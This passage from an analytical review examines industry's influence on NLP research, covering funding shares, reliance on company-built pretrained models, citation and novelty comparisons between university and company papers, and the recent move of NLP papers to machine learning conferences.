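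Judging by the acknowledgements in papers, company money plays a much smaller role. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) used the funders named in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Companies funded 11% of the papers at ACL and EMNLP, the two NLP conferences in the set. Across all ten conferences, the company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and nonprofit bodies funded about half of the papers.

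The 11% and the 66% are compatible, since a professor with one company grant may write dozens of papers with public funding. The 11% is also a minimum, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and a paper by salaried company researchers counts as unfunded if it has no outside funder.

### The models and datasets that papers use

*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined how NLP research relies on companies. The researchers read 100 papers drawn at random from the 829 in the main EMNLP 2022 proceedings. They classified 44 as industry papers because at least one author worked at a for-profit company. Another 50 were academic, a group that included government laboratories, and six involved nonprofits but no companies.

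For each paper they recorded the cited work that mattered most to its results:

- the pretrained models it used;
- the datasets it used for training or testing;
- the earlier best scores that it tried to beat;
- for papers working under a restriction, such as very few training examples, the score of an unrestricted system.

If a model had started from another model's weights, they also added the earlier model, and continued back to one trained from scratch. They ignored citations of designs such as the Transformer, because anyone can reuse a design and pretraining is usually the expensive part.

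Eighty-seven of the 100 papers used at least one pretrained model. The proportion was 86% for both academic and industry papers, and nearly all the models came from companies or had company co-authors. Among cited work published in 2022, most of the models, datasets, earlier best scores and unrestricted scores had a company author. Only 13.3% of that year's Anthology papers had a company author, so Aitken and colleagues conclude that companies received more than three times their expected share of the important citations.

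That comparison exaggerates the difference. The 13.3% covers only the 100 largest listed firms and includes workshop papers, while Aitken and colleagues counted authors from any for-profit company. By their rule, 44% of the EMNLP papers they sampled were industry papers, so industry's majority of important citations is only somewhat above its share of papers at this conference. The gap is probably wider for older citations, because companies wrote a smaller share of papers in earlier years. Widely used papers also differ from the average paper regardless of who writes them.

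The results also depend on whether one company author is enough to count a paper as industry. When Aitken and colleagues instead required a majority of authors to be from companies, the number of industry papers in their sample fell from 44 to 23. Companies' share of citations was still higher than their share of papers in the Anthology, but by a smaller margin.

The finding on pretrained models holds whichever baseline is used. Academic groups at EMNLP in 2022 almost always built on a model that someone else had trained, and nearly all of those models had company authors. Only seven papers in the sample introduced a new pretrained model, and five of them had a company author. Industry papers also introduced more datasets (16, against 10 from academic teams), while academic teams wrote more papers analysing existing systems (11 against 5).

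Aitken and colleagues define reliance as needing something so much that one could not succeed without it. Citations show use but not reliance in this sense. A group may choose BERT for convenience, or because reviewers expect a comparison with it, even when another model would do. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers about such choices. Several described a "software lottery", in which methods spread partly because shared software makes them easy to use. Researchers in earlier decades had more often written their own programs. Some interviewees worried that the field now concentrated on too few methods.

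The terms of access also affect how risky this dependence is. Google cannot take back copies of BERT that people have already downloaded, so a university can keep using and studying them. But a company can change or withdraw a model that researchers reach only through its servers. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model used in many published experiments. It restored access for researchers after they objected.

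*Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025, from across the sciences, that cite large pretrained models. Within the same field and year, papers with company co-authors were more likely to modify or build on a model than to mention it or use it unchanged. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from companies (free use of their servers or models) were less likely to use open-weight models. The credits may have steered researchers to closed models, but researchers who had already chosen a closed model would also have had more reason to apply for credits.

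### Conflicts of interest

Under the definition that Bosten and Kleinberg adopt, a person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and also have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. An example is a professor who reviews methods for the research community while drawing a salary from a company that sells one of them. A professor with this conflict may still judge fairly.

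Bosten and Kleinberg count every paper with a company author as having a conflict, which is much broader than their definition. The count includes papers written entirely by company staff, whose employer is clear from the first page, and papers on which a university author and a company engineer each have only one job. But it leaves out professors who have a large company grant and no company post. Their 27.65% is best read as another measure of company authorship. The share of papers with a conflict in the ordinary sense could be lower or higher.

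Bosten and Kleinberg base their concern on medicine and nutrition. Drug trials sponsored by manufacturers tend to favour the sponsor's product. In one review of nutrition research, studies fully funded by industry were seven times more likely to reach favourable conclusions than studies without industry money. Bosten and Kleinberg did not test whether NLP papers have the same bias. Other groups can often rerun an NLP experiment within days if the code and model are public, which gives some protection that drug trials lack, but this protection is weak for closed models.

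In Aitken and colleagues' sample, 94% of academic papers linked to public code or data, compared with 75% of papers with a company author. When papers were classified by the affiliation of most of their authors, the figures were 86% for academic papers and 78% for company papers. The sample was so small that this second gap could easily be due to chance.

Bosten and Kleinberg propose requiring authors to declare their interests when they submit a paper. Many scientific journals require this, but the ACL did not at the time. Aitken and colleagues would go further and have authors list all their sources of funding, which the Anthology would label as public or private. This would also provide the funding information that Abdalla and colleagues had to look for in people's CVs.

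### Are company papers cited more?

Papers with company authors receive more citations on average, mainly because more of them become very widely cited. *Who should I Collaborate with?* (Abuwala, Zhang and Wang, 2023) counted the citations that about 13,000 NLP papers from 2012 to 2020 received within three years of publication.

| Citations within three years | University only | Company only | Hybrid |
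|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 88.3% | 86.1% | 90.7% |
| 10 or more | 54.8% | 56.8% | 62.6% |
| 50 or more | 9.6% | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| 100 or more | 2.9% | 6.9% | 4.1% |

The hybrid group combines cooperation papers with papers from government laboratories and research institutes, such as Ai2, so it does not measure only work between universities and companies. The study's figures for the most cited papers are unreliable. They show no company paper with 2,000 citations, although BERT, which four Google researchers published at NAACL in 2019, passed that number well within three years. The error has little effect on the lower thresholds, where a few papers do not change the figures much.

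Abdalla and colleagues divided each paper's citations by its age, took the median for each institution, and found large differences between companies. Meta's papers had a median of 8.0 citations a year, Alphabet's 4.5 and Microsoft's 2.8, compared with 3.2 for Stanford and 2.1 for Carnegie Mellon. IBM had 1.6 and Amazon 1.5. Averaged over all institutions, including small ones, the median was almost the same for companies (1.77) as for universities (1.74), so only a few companies had an advantage. The age of the papers explains part of this advantage, since Meta has published NLP papers only since 2008, and far more people now write papers and cite others.

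The gap looks larger across all of AI. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023) reports that papers written jointly by universities and companies receive, on average, three times as many citations as papers from universities alone and over 50% more than papers from companies alone. Most papers in every group have fewer than ten citations, so these averages depend heavily on a small number of highly cited papers.

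Papers with company funding also do well. Gnewuch and colleagues found a median of 86 citations for them, compared with 44 for papers with only public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. Some of their other results are weaker than they appear:

- They report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funding. But each group had its own threshold: 570 citations for company-funded papers and 893 for the others.
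- They report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and take this to explain 13.3% of the variation. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%.
- They call company-funded research increasingly insular because it cites other company-funded papers more than average. By their own measure, the other two groups favour their own kind even more.

Much of the citation advantage could be due to selection, because companies recruit researchers who already write widely cited papers and choose strong university partners. According to Abdalla and colleagues' summary, a 2020 study by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed found that large companies worked mainly with universities ranked in the world's top 50. In Abuwala and colleagues' data, Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua and the University of Washington are among the five universities with the most hybrid papers.

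Larger teams are another possible cause. More authors can do more experiments, and they have more colleagues who might cite the paper and more later papers in which to cite it themselves. A fair test would compare papers with and without company authors that match in university, topic and team size. None of the NLP citation counts above does this. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that, across AI as a whole, papers with company authors had about twice as many citations as other papers and still tended to have more after adjusting for topic. Fashionable topics therefore do not explain the whole gap, but differences in the researchers or their universities could still contribute to it.

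Chen and colleagues also measured the novelty of the 14,812 papers in their sample. They extracted the methods, datasets, tools and metrics named in each paper and scored it by how many of the possible pairs were unusual. They classed the top tenth as novel, which included 5.2% of papers from companies alone, 10.2% from universities and 11.4% from mixed teams. After they adjusted for team size, highly ranked institutions, international cooperation, topic and year, university and mixed papers remained about four percentage points ahead of company papers. The mixed teams' lead over universities shrank from 1.2 points to about 0.5, too small to distinguish from chance.

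### Capture or useful collaboration

Critics of companies' role in research call it "capture" when a company's influence changes what scientists study or report. Aitken and colleagues say their work is "not proof of industry capture". Proof would require evidence that, without the company, researchers would have asked different questions or described their results differently. Heavy use of Google's models is consistent with capture, but researchers may also use them because they are useful and universities could not easily make them.

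One well-known case comes close to direct evidence of a company discouraging research on the risks of language models. In late 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru objected and soon left the company. Gebru called the departure a dismissal, while Google called it a resignation. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, appeared in March 2021 with Emily Bender of the University of Washington as its first author. Google could not stop Bender from publishing because she worked for a university. It is not known how often companies discourage such work without anyone hearing of it.

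Companies can also influence research without instructing anyone. A student who hopes for an internship may choose a topic that interests companies, and a group that can download BERT may drop a project that would require a different kind of model. These effects are harder to separate from ordinary scientific fashion. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees described a recurring cycle in NLP in which a new method succeeds and many researchers apply it to every available task, then turn their attention to its faults. Several thought the latest cycle had narrowed the field more than earlier ones, but such cycles began before companies took the lead in language models.

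Government funding can also influence research. Senior interviewees recalled that DARPA once funded NLP groups without requiring particular results. One said this changed after Anthony Tether became director in 2001 and began to demand yearly measurements. Some said the emphasis on scores had reduced support for ideas that did not work immediately, including neural networks. Others thought common tests had helped the field advance.

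Mixed teams of university and company researchers do not produce fewer unusual combinations than university teams. This is evidence against a simple version of the capture argument, in which working with a company makes university researchers more conventional. But a paper can combine unfamiliar methods and still pursue a question that suits the company, and Chen and colleagues do not claim to have found a causal effect.

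Some evidence from other fields indicates that company funding helps research output up to a point. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which professors with industry funding published more than their colleagues. Bosten and Kleinberg describe an Italian study in which research output rose with industry funding at first, but the benefit vanished as the funding grew. Productive professors attract more funding, so neither pattern proves that the money caused the output.

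*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 people who had written at least two papers at the field's own venues in the previous three years. Of those who took a side, 74% agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field's direction; the share was 82% among academics and 58% among people in industry. Respondents also expected industry to remain influential, with 82% saying it was more likely than universities to produce the most cited papers of the next ten years.

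The respondents were only about 5% of the eligible authors, and many had heard of the survey on Twitter. Americans were overrepresented (58% of respondents, against 35% of ACL members), and researchers in China were underrepresented (3% against 9%). Even if half of the field's authors worked in industry and answered as the survey's industry respondents did, 70% would still say that companies had too much influence. The shortage of researchers in China could change the result more, since nobody knows how their answers would have differed.

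Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others would answer. On average, respondents underestimated by more than 15 percentage points the share who agreed that companies had too much influence. Over 72% said the field put too much emphasis on making models larger, and only 17% believed that larger versions of existing methods would be enough to solve every important practical problem in NLP.

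## Whether university and company research grew more alike, 2000 to 2022

Joint papers, company grants and shared models gave universities and companies reasons to work on similar things. But two groups can write some papers together and still do quite different research the rest of the time. In the proximity study, Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the contents of the 17,783 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. They define knowledge proximity as the similarity between two groups' methods, tools, datasets and subjects.

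### Comparing terms and abstracts

Five NLP researchers marked the methods (such as BERT), tools (PyTorch), metrics (BLEU) and datasets (SQuAD) mentioned in 50 papers. Pairs of annotators who labelled the same papers agreed closely, with scores of 0.83 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then used the labelled sentences to train SciBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on scientific papers, to find these kinds of terms in the remaining papers. Its F1 score on test sentences was 87 out of 100. After merging variant names, deleting vague terms such as "model" and dropping terms that appeared fewer than five times in a year, they had 37,448 terms, which they call entities.

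For each year, Zhao and colleagues made one list of counts for university papers and one for company papers. Cooperation papers form a separate group and belong to neither list. If universities use n terms u₁, u₂, … uₙ times and companies use them c₁, c₂, … cₙ times, the similarity of the two lists is

cos(U, C) = (u₁c₁ + u₂c₂ + … + uₙcₙ) / [√(u₁² + … + uₙ²) × √(c₁² + … + cₙ²)].

This cosine similarity is 1 when both sides use every term in the same proportions and 0 when they have no terms in common. Suppose university papers mention BERT 40 times, BLEU 30 times and the dictionary database WordNet 20 times. If company papers mention only BLEU, ten times, the similarity is 300 / (53.9 × 10) = 0.56. If they instead mention BERT eight times and BLEU six times, it is 500 / (53.9 × 10) = 0.93. The similarity can be high even when company papers have far fewer mentions, because it depends only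 on the proportions.

Counting terms misses papers that deal with the same subject in different words, so Zhao and colleagues also compared titles and abstracts using SimCSE, a method that turns a text into a vector, or embedding. During training, each text passes through a neural network twice, with different parts of the network switched off at random. The training makes the two resulting vectors similar and pushes the vectors of other texts away.

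The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity between each university paper and every company paper from a given year, and between each company paper and every university paper. For each paper, they recorded the 90th percentile of these values. If it was above 0.736, they counted the paper as highly similar to the other side's work that year. This part of the study covers 13,225 papers.

### When the similarity rose

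Both measures rose between 2000 and 2022. The similarity of the term counts increased slowly until 2018 and then quickly, as BERT and other pretrained models spread. Similarity in methods alone followed the same pattern. Similarity in tools and datasets rose in stages, while metrics were similar throughout, since researchers in both sectors report standard scores such as accuracy and F1.

Common terms have a very large effect on cosine similarity. In the 17,783 papers, accuracy has a count of 10,696 and PyTorch has a count of 742. If universities and companies both used the terms in those proportions, accuracy would add about 200 times as much as PyTorch to the numerator. A high score for all terms together can therefore hide differences in the use of less common tools and datasets. The separate result for methods is more informative, although a few names such as BERT and Transformer probably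 account for much of it too.

Zhao and colleagues also compared each year's company papers with university papers from other years. Before 2014, papers several years apart were still much alike. After 2018, a gap of three years noticeably lowered the similarity. Universities and companies were changing their methods faster, and at about the same time.

The comparison of abstracts gives a less even picture, with the highest similarity after 2018 but also peaks for university papers from around 2009 and 2014. The earlier company papers most similar to these were mainly about machine translation. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that companies' practical needs drew university research towards translation, and that university methods then helped solve companies' problems. The history of translation from IBM to Google fits that account, but similar abstracts cannot show who influenced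 whom. Government translation contests, for instance, gave universities and companies the same task, which could also have made their abstracts similar.

Company papers resembled university papers more often than the reverse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because a company paper has more university papers to match with, and because universities cover a wider range of subjects. The second explanation is more convincing, because a larger pool of papers makes a single very close match more likely but has much less effect on the level of similarity that a tenth of the pool exceeds.

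### Universities' place in the network of terms

Zhao and colleagues measured how much university, company and cooperation papers each helped connect the field's vocabulary. For each year, they linked entities that occurred in the same paper and found the largest connected network. They then removed each group of papers in turn and measured how much of the network disappeared. In the early years, removing university papers shrank the network the most. Company and cooperation papers became more important from about 2010, and the change accelerated after 2018.

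Zhao and colleagues conclude that universities' dominance weakened. But they count joint university-company papers separately, so the measured role of universities shrinks when professors start working with companies, even if those professors write as much as before. A larger network also has more alternative links between terms, which makes it less dependent on any one group's papers. The result is better evidence for a decline in the centrality of university-only papers than for a decline in the centrality of university researchers.

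The networks also became less divided, as measured by modularity, a score that is high when terms form tight clusters with few links between them. Until 2012 the company network was the most divided, with a score above 0.3 that was still rising. Statistical machine translation was at its centre, while the hubs of the university network were general methods such as n-grams (short word sequences) and support vector machines (a way of sorting examples into classes). The company score fell between 2013 and 2017, and after 2018 all three groups had low scores, with BERT and Transformer as the main hubs. Part of the fall may come from growth in the number of papers, because small networks with few links tend to have higher modularity even when the links are random.

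### The effect of growing paper numbers

More papers can also raise the cosine similarity of term counts without any change in what people study. Zhao and colleagues have only 1,409 company papers for the whole period, an average of 61 a year, with fewer in the early years. In a small sample, many terms are missing by chance, which makes company research look less similar to university research than it is.

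A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Imagine that universities and companies have exactly the same interests, that all terms are equally popular, and that mentions fall on terms at random. If universities mention each term a times on average and companies b times, the expected similarity is about

√[a / (1 + a) × b / (1 + b)].

With ten university mentions and one company mention per term, the value is 0.67. If universities and companies both write ten times as much, it rises to 0.95, even though their interests have not changed.

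The effect in the real data is probably smaller, since a few very common terms dominate the formula and even a small sample measures those fairly well. Dropping terms with fewer than five mentions a year may have the opposite effect, because it removes more of the vocabulary in a year with few papers, leaving mostly the standard terms that everyone uses. The net effect on the trend is uncertain.

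Zhao and colleagues checked the stability of their similarity measure by resampling. For each year they drew random samples of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the papers, ten times each, and calculated how much the results varied relative to their average. Except in the 10% samples, similarity varied significantly less than the traditional measures they compared it with, which are based on how often universities and companies publish together.

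This makes it unlikely that a year's result depends on a few unusual papers. The number of papers could still affect the result, because small samples can give stable values that are consistently too low. In the example above, repeated samples with one company mention per term would keep giving values near 0.67. Only comparing the averages from small and large samples would reveal this.

Drawing the same number of papers from each sector and year would be a better test. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, used this kind of control for a different question, whether university or company papers cover a wider range of topics. The study included about 9,250 AI papers with public code, of which 3,272 were on NLP. Houssard cut the larger group to the size of the smaller one 1,000 times and averaged the results. University papers still covered a wider range of topics than papers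 with company authors, so their greater number does not explain the difference.

The number of papers also cannot easily explain the faster turnover after 2018. The conferences published many papers in both 2019 and 2022, so if numbers alone determined similarity, company papers from one year should closely match university papers from the other. Zhao and colleagues instead found a clear drop in similarity across the three-year gap. The field's methods changed and both sides adopted the new ones, but how much more alike their research has become since 2000 remains uncertain.

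Universities and companies can use the same methods and still work differently. Houssard found that company teams did more to make their code usable, with more examples and documentation. Among 100 popular projects from each group, those with a company author averaged 29 main code authors, compared with 17 for university projects. Python made up about 43% of the programming languages in university projects and 37% in company and mixed ones. Mixed projects made the most use of CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips.

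In most of these respects, and in their choice of topics, mixed teams were closer to companies than to universities. Houssard concludes that any convergence happens through mixed teams. The proximity study leaves mixed teams out of its comparison of university and company papers, so if professors changed their methods mainly when they worked with companies, it would miss much of the change. But Houssard mostly compares groups without following them over time, so the results cannot show whether working with a company changed the professors or companies chose professors who already worked that way.

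### Who cites whom

Citations are more direct evidence of influence than similar vocabulary is, since an author who cites a paper at least knows of it. Zhao and colleagues looked up the references in the same conference papers and found institutions for 466,856 of these references. They classified the cited papers as university, company or cooperation papers.

Between 2000 and 2012, the share of citations going to university papers rose and the share going to company papers fell. The trend reversed in 2013, as neural networks spread. After the Transformer appeared in 2017, company authors cited other company papers especially often and university papers less. University papers still received over half of the citations from each of the three groups. Cooperation papers received about 30% of all citations by the end of the period, leaving less than 20% for papers written by companies alone.

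Companies thus became a more important source of research without replacing universities. The figures also understate the role of university researchers, who co-wrote every cooperation paper.

Company authors appear to favour each other's work more than university authors do. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, reported this for AI conferences and described an "industry bubble". Zhao and colleagues found the same difference in NLP using the same measure.

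Excess self-citation compares each group's references with the average for all papers. Suppose 20% of all references are to company papers and 50% are to university papers, but in company papers those shares are 30% and 45%. The excess for companies is then (30 − 20) − (45 − 50) = 15 percentage points.

The calculation makes smaller groups seem more inward-looking. Universities write most of the papers, so the average largely reflects their habits and they cannot differ much from it. Excluding cooperation papers, there are about nine university papers for every company paper. If all papers had equally long reference lists, the formula would give companies an excess about nine times that of universities, whatever the real gap in their citing habits. Comparing the two groups' references directly would avoid this problem.

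The age of the cited work may also contribute. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues found that company-funded AI papers cite more recent work and fewer older papers than papers with no named funder. Companies wrote a larger share of recent papers, so authors who prefer recent work will cite more company papers even if they ignore who wrote them.

The excess for universities has grown since 2016. Zhao and colleagues suspected that this was related to the cost of computing, and looked at 642 papers that mentioned hardware such as GPUs. These papers cited university work less than other papers did, even after the researchers matched them with papers of similar age, team size and reference list length. Papers that require a lot of computing probably build more on company work. But mentioning a GPU is a crude sign of heavy computing use, and the matching did not account for the papers' subjects.

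### Balanced references and similar content

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether papers that cite a more even mix of sources are also closer to the other side's research. They measured the concentration of each paper's references with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares going to university, company and cooperation papers:

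H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃².

H is 1 if all the references go to one group and 0.33 if they split equally among the three groups. A paper with 25 references, about the average, might cite 20 university papers, three company papers and two cooperation papers. Its H is 0.80² + 0.12² + 0.08² = 0.66. If the split were 15, five and five, H would be 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.44.

The outcome is how similar a paper's title and abstract are to those of the other side's papers from the same year. The table gives the change in similarity associated with an increase of 1 in H, after adjusting for the year, the type of institution and the numbers of authors, institutions and references.

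| Period | Papers | Coefficient of H | Variance explained by the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2012 | 3,726 | −0.014 | 6.5% |
| 2013–2017 | 3,002 | −0.045 | 5.4% |
| 2018–2022 | 6,497 | −0.043 | 3.9% |

The negative signs mean that papers with more evenly spread references were more similar to the other side's work. For the two papers above, H differs by 0.22, so in 2018–2022 the second paper's expected similarity is about 0.01 higher (0.22 × 0.043), or about a quarter of the standard deviation across papers.

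The relation is therefore real but weak. The models explain only 2% to 7% of the variation between papers, with or without the adjustments, and some of that comes from the other factors in the models.

Zhao and colleagues describe citations and similarity as reinforcing each other, but acknowledge that their data cannot separate cause from effect. The choice of subject might explain the whole pattern. A university paper that adapts BERT to a new task is likely to cite both company and university work and to resemble what companies publish. A paper on the grammar of a little-studied language would probably do neither. Such papers could differ in this way even if no knowledge passed between universities and companies during the study.

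H also does not depend on which group receives the citations. A paper that cites 20 company papers, three university papers and two cooperation papers has the same H as the first example. A low value means that a paper draws on several groups, but it does not show that knowledge flows equally in both directions.

The researchers found the same relation in yearly averages, where citations became less concentrated as similarity rose. This adds little evidence, because there are only 23 years of data and both measures changed steadily over that time. Almost any two quantities that did so would be correlated.

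### Novelty in papers and patents

Researchers can use the same methods and datasets but combine them in more or less unusual ways. In their novelty study, Zhao and colleagues compared how unusual these combinations were at universities and companies, using the conference papers and US language-processing patents.

They used SciBERT to turn the name of each entity into a vector of 768 numbers and defined the distance between entities x and y as

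D(x, y) = 1 − cos(x, y).

The researchers classed the most distant tenth of entity pairs as novel. A document's novelty score is the share of its pairs that are novel. The average paper has about 35 entities, which form 35 × 34 / 2 = 595 pairs. The average score is 0.10, so about 60 of those pairs are novel.

This measures how different two terms are in meaning, not whether anyone has combined them before. Among the highest-scoring papers, the most distant pairs are a method and a metric, although papers routinely report a metric for a method. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the scores against a reliable standard, such as expert judgements of which papers were novel.

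The analysis covers 16,295 papers and 20,934 patents. The table shows how university and joint work differs from work by companies alone. An asterisk marks differences that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference.

| Difference from companies | Papers: universities | Papers: joint | Patents: universities | Patents: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003* | 0.003 | 0.022* | 0.026* |
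| Average score, adjusted | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.013* | 0.022 |
| Log odds of a top-tenth score | 0.331* | 0.158 | 0.762* | 0.695* |
| Log odds of a top-tenth score, adjusted | 0.204 | 0.057 | 0.369* | 0.502 |

The analysis adjusts for the year and the numbers of authors, institutions and entities. For patents, it also adjusts for the number of technical classes and the size of the patent family.

University and company papers have almost the same average novelty, but university papers may be somewhat more likely to score in the top tenth. The adjusted coefficient of 0.204 means that their odds of doing so are e^0.204 = 1.23 times those of company papers. If 10% of company papers reached the top tenth, about 12% of comparable university papers would. Based on the study's standard error, the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.99 to 1.52, so there may be no difference.

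The evidence is stronger for patents, where the adjusted odds are 1.45 times as high for universities as for companies, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 1.90. But patent lawyers often choose broad wording to widen a patent's protection. The most common "tools" in the patents are phrases such as "computer system" and "storage medium", and the most common "datasets" include "emoji" and "email". Some of the difference may therefore come from how universities and companies write patents.

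In both papers and patents, companies combined datasets with more distant methods, tools and metrics than universities did. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to companies' access to more data, which is plausible because a company can study search queries or customer messages that no university holds. However, the comparison uses yearly averages without the adjustments in the table. Universities combined tools and metrics in more unusual ways, and the two groups barely differed in how they combined methods with other methods.

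### Whether collaboration makes papers more novel

In this study, working with a university made little difference to the novelty of company papers. After adjustment, joint papers had 1.06 times the odds of a top-tenth novelty score, with a plausible range of 0.82 to 1.36. Zhao and colleagues advise governments to encourage joint patents but not to require joint papers, and suggest that companies share data with universities instead. The advice on patents has little support because it rests on at most 71 joint patents and the adjusted differences could be due to chance.

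Earlier studies reached different conclusions about mixed teams, although all of them found company papers the least novel.

| Study | What counts as novel | Mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Distant pairs of methods, tools, metrics and datasets in NLP papers | More novel than companies, about level with universities |
| Zhao and colleagues, novelty study | Nearly the same | No clear difference from companies |
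| Liang and colleagues | Unusual pairs of cited journals and conferences in AI papers | Between universities and companies |
| Houssard | Unusual pairs of topics in AI papers with public code | Similar to companies |

The disagreement between the two NLP studies is the hardest to explain, because both come from the same research group and use papers from the same conferences. Chen and colleagues found that mixed teams had an adjusted lead of about four percentage points over companies. This means that mixed teams' odds of scoring in the top tenth were nearly twice those of companies, well outside the range in the later study.

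The studies differ even before adjustment, so the adjustments are not the main reason for the gap. In the raw figures, mixed teams have about 2.4 times companies' odds in Chen and colleagues' study and 1.2 times in Zhao and colleagues' study. The vectors may be one cause, because Chen and colleagues took theirs from a model they had trained to recognise entities, which could change which pairs look distant. They also ranked all years together, while Zhao and colleagues ranked each year separately.

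The choice of papers also differs. Zhao and colleagues dropped documents with fewer than five entities or a novelty score of zero, about 4% of the university, company and cooperation papers. If company papers scored zero unusually often, dropping those papers would make company research look more novel. A result that changes this much between two similar methods is a weak basis for policy on collaboration.

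Liang and colleagues measured novelty from a paper's citations rather than by recognising terms. For every pair of journals or conferences that a paper cites, they compared the pair's actual frequency with its expected frequency in a randomly rearranged citation network. They counted a paper as novel if its most unusual pairs were much rarer than expected. They applied this method to about 205,000 AI papers from 1995 to 2020 and adjusted for field, team size and the authors' experience and citation record.

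On the scale used by Liang and colleagues, university teams scored 9.5 above the overall level, mixed teams 2.0 above it and company teams 11.5 below it. Mixed teams were closer to university teams (7.5 points away) than to company teams (13.4 points), which does not support Liang and colleagues' conclusion that mixed teams behave much like company teams. NLP scored lowest of the five AI fields, about 46 points below robotics, the highest, so by this measure a team's field matters more than whether it is at a university or a company.

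The novelty of university papers did not bring them more citations. Liang and colleagues found that company papers from 2015 were 74% more likely than university papers to be in the most-cited 10% after five years. Among the NLP papers that Zhao and colleagues studied, those with high novelty scores received fewer citations within five years than the rest. Readers may take longer to discover unusual work, or high novelty scores may go to papers that combine distant subjects without much success.

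Liang and colleagues divided mixed teams by the employers of the first author, who usually does most of the work, and the last author, who often supervises it. The papers tended to be more novel and less cited, like those of university teams, when both worked at universities, and were more conventional and more cited when both worked at companies.

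## 2023 to 2026: what each side publishes and who builds the leading models

Most counts of university and company papers in NLP rely on the ACL Anthology or its main conferences, so they miss some of the field's most influential work. OpenAI published GPT-3 and its later work on training models with human feedback at NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper also appeared there, and Microsoft's LoRA, a way of adapting a large model with less computing power, appeared at ICLR.

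### The move to machine learning conferences

David Jurgens of the University of Michigan measured this change in *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences*, using 141,710 papers that 23 venues published between 2010 and 2026. A language model classified 63,132 of them as NLP based on their titles and abstracts, without the venue names. About 46,700 of these came from the ACL's own conferences, workshops and journals, 9,705 from general machine learning venues, and 6,746 from AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI as a whole.

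The ACL venues are still growing fast, from about 975 papers in 2015 to more than 8,700 in 2025, a ninefold increase. Over the same decade, the number of NLP papers at general machine learning venues increased about twentyfold.

Newcomers could have caused this shift even if established researchers had not changed where they published. Jurgens therefore followed 4,181 people who had written at least three NLP papers between 2015 and 2020, had worked mostly on NLP in those years, and published on it again after 2020. Until 2020, these researchers published between 76% and 80% of their papers at ACL venues in an average year. By 2025 the share was 63%. The share at general machine learning venues rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025, while the share at AAAI and IJCAI fell from 19% to 7%.

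Jurgens also compared the share of each author's papers that appeared at ACL venues in 2015–2020 with the share in 2021–2026. An author who went from 8 of 10 papers to 12 of 20 counts as a fall of 20 percentage points. Lasting differences between authors don't affect the average of these changes, and neither does the number of papers newcomers write.

| Venue | Average change in an author's share of papers, in percentage points |
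|---|---|
| Main programmes of ACL conferences | −19.2 |
| Findings | +14.8 |
| ACL workshops and resource conferences | −5.0 |
| ACL journals | +0.4 |
| General machine learning venues | +8.6 |
| AAAI and IJCAI | −4.6 |

(The changes add up to about −5 instead of zero, presumably because some papers fall outside these groups.)

In 2020 the ACL conferences introduced Findings, a track for papers that are good enough to publish but not selected for the main programme. Findings took most of the share that the main programmes lost, so the ACL venues' combined share fell by only about nine percentage points. The gain for machine learning venues is smaller than the rise from 4% to 31% because it compares six-year averages, and much of the shift came late in the period.

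Jurgens chose people who had concentrated on NLP in the earlier years, so some drift would be expected in any period. Comparing newcomers avoids this problem. Among 3,568 people with at least three first-author NLP papers, 84% of those who started in 2019 published most of their first three at ACL venues, compared with 74% of those who started in 2024. The share who published mostly at general machine learning venues rose from 5% to 21%. People who started in 2024 had only about two years to write three papers, so that group contains unusually fast writers, who may prefer different venues.

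Changes in research topics explain only part of the move from ACL venues to machine learning venues. Jurgens divided the gain at machine learning venues into a part due to new topics and a part due to authors sending work on the same topics to different venues. When topics were defined as broad subject categories, authors' choice of different venues accounted for 58% of the gain. With narrower topics, changes in topic explained more of the ACL venues' loss. Authors have shifted towards reasoning and efficiency in large models, which machine learning conferences also cover.

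### The citation advantage

Papers at general machine learning venues also receive more citations than similar ACL papers. Jurgens matched each machine learning paper with the three ACL papers from the same year whose text was most similar, and found that the machine learning papers had about 75% more citations. The advantage rose to 118% when Jurgens compared papers by the same author, which suggests that the gap doesn't exist only because famous researchers prefer NeurIPS.

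Authors may still send their strongest papers to NeurIPS or ICLR, and matching papers by text cannot detect that. The ACL group also appears to include Findings and workshop papers, which are selected less strictly than papers in the main programmes. Jurgens describes the advantage as an effect of the venue when presenting the results, but the evidence better supports the more cautious statement in the limitations that the study makes no causal claim.

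### What the move does to counts of company papers

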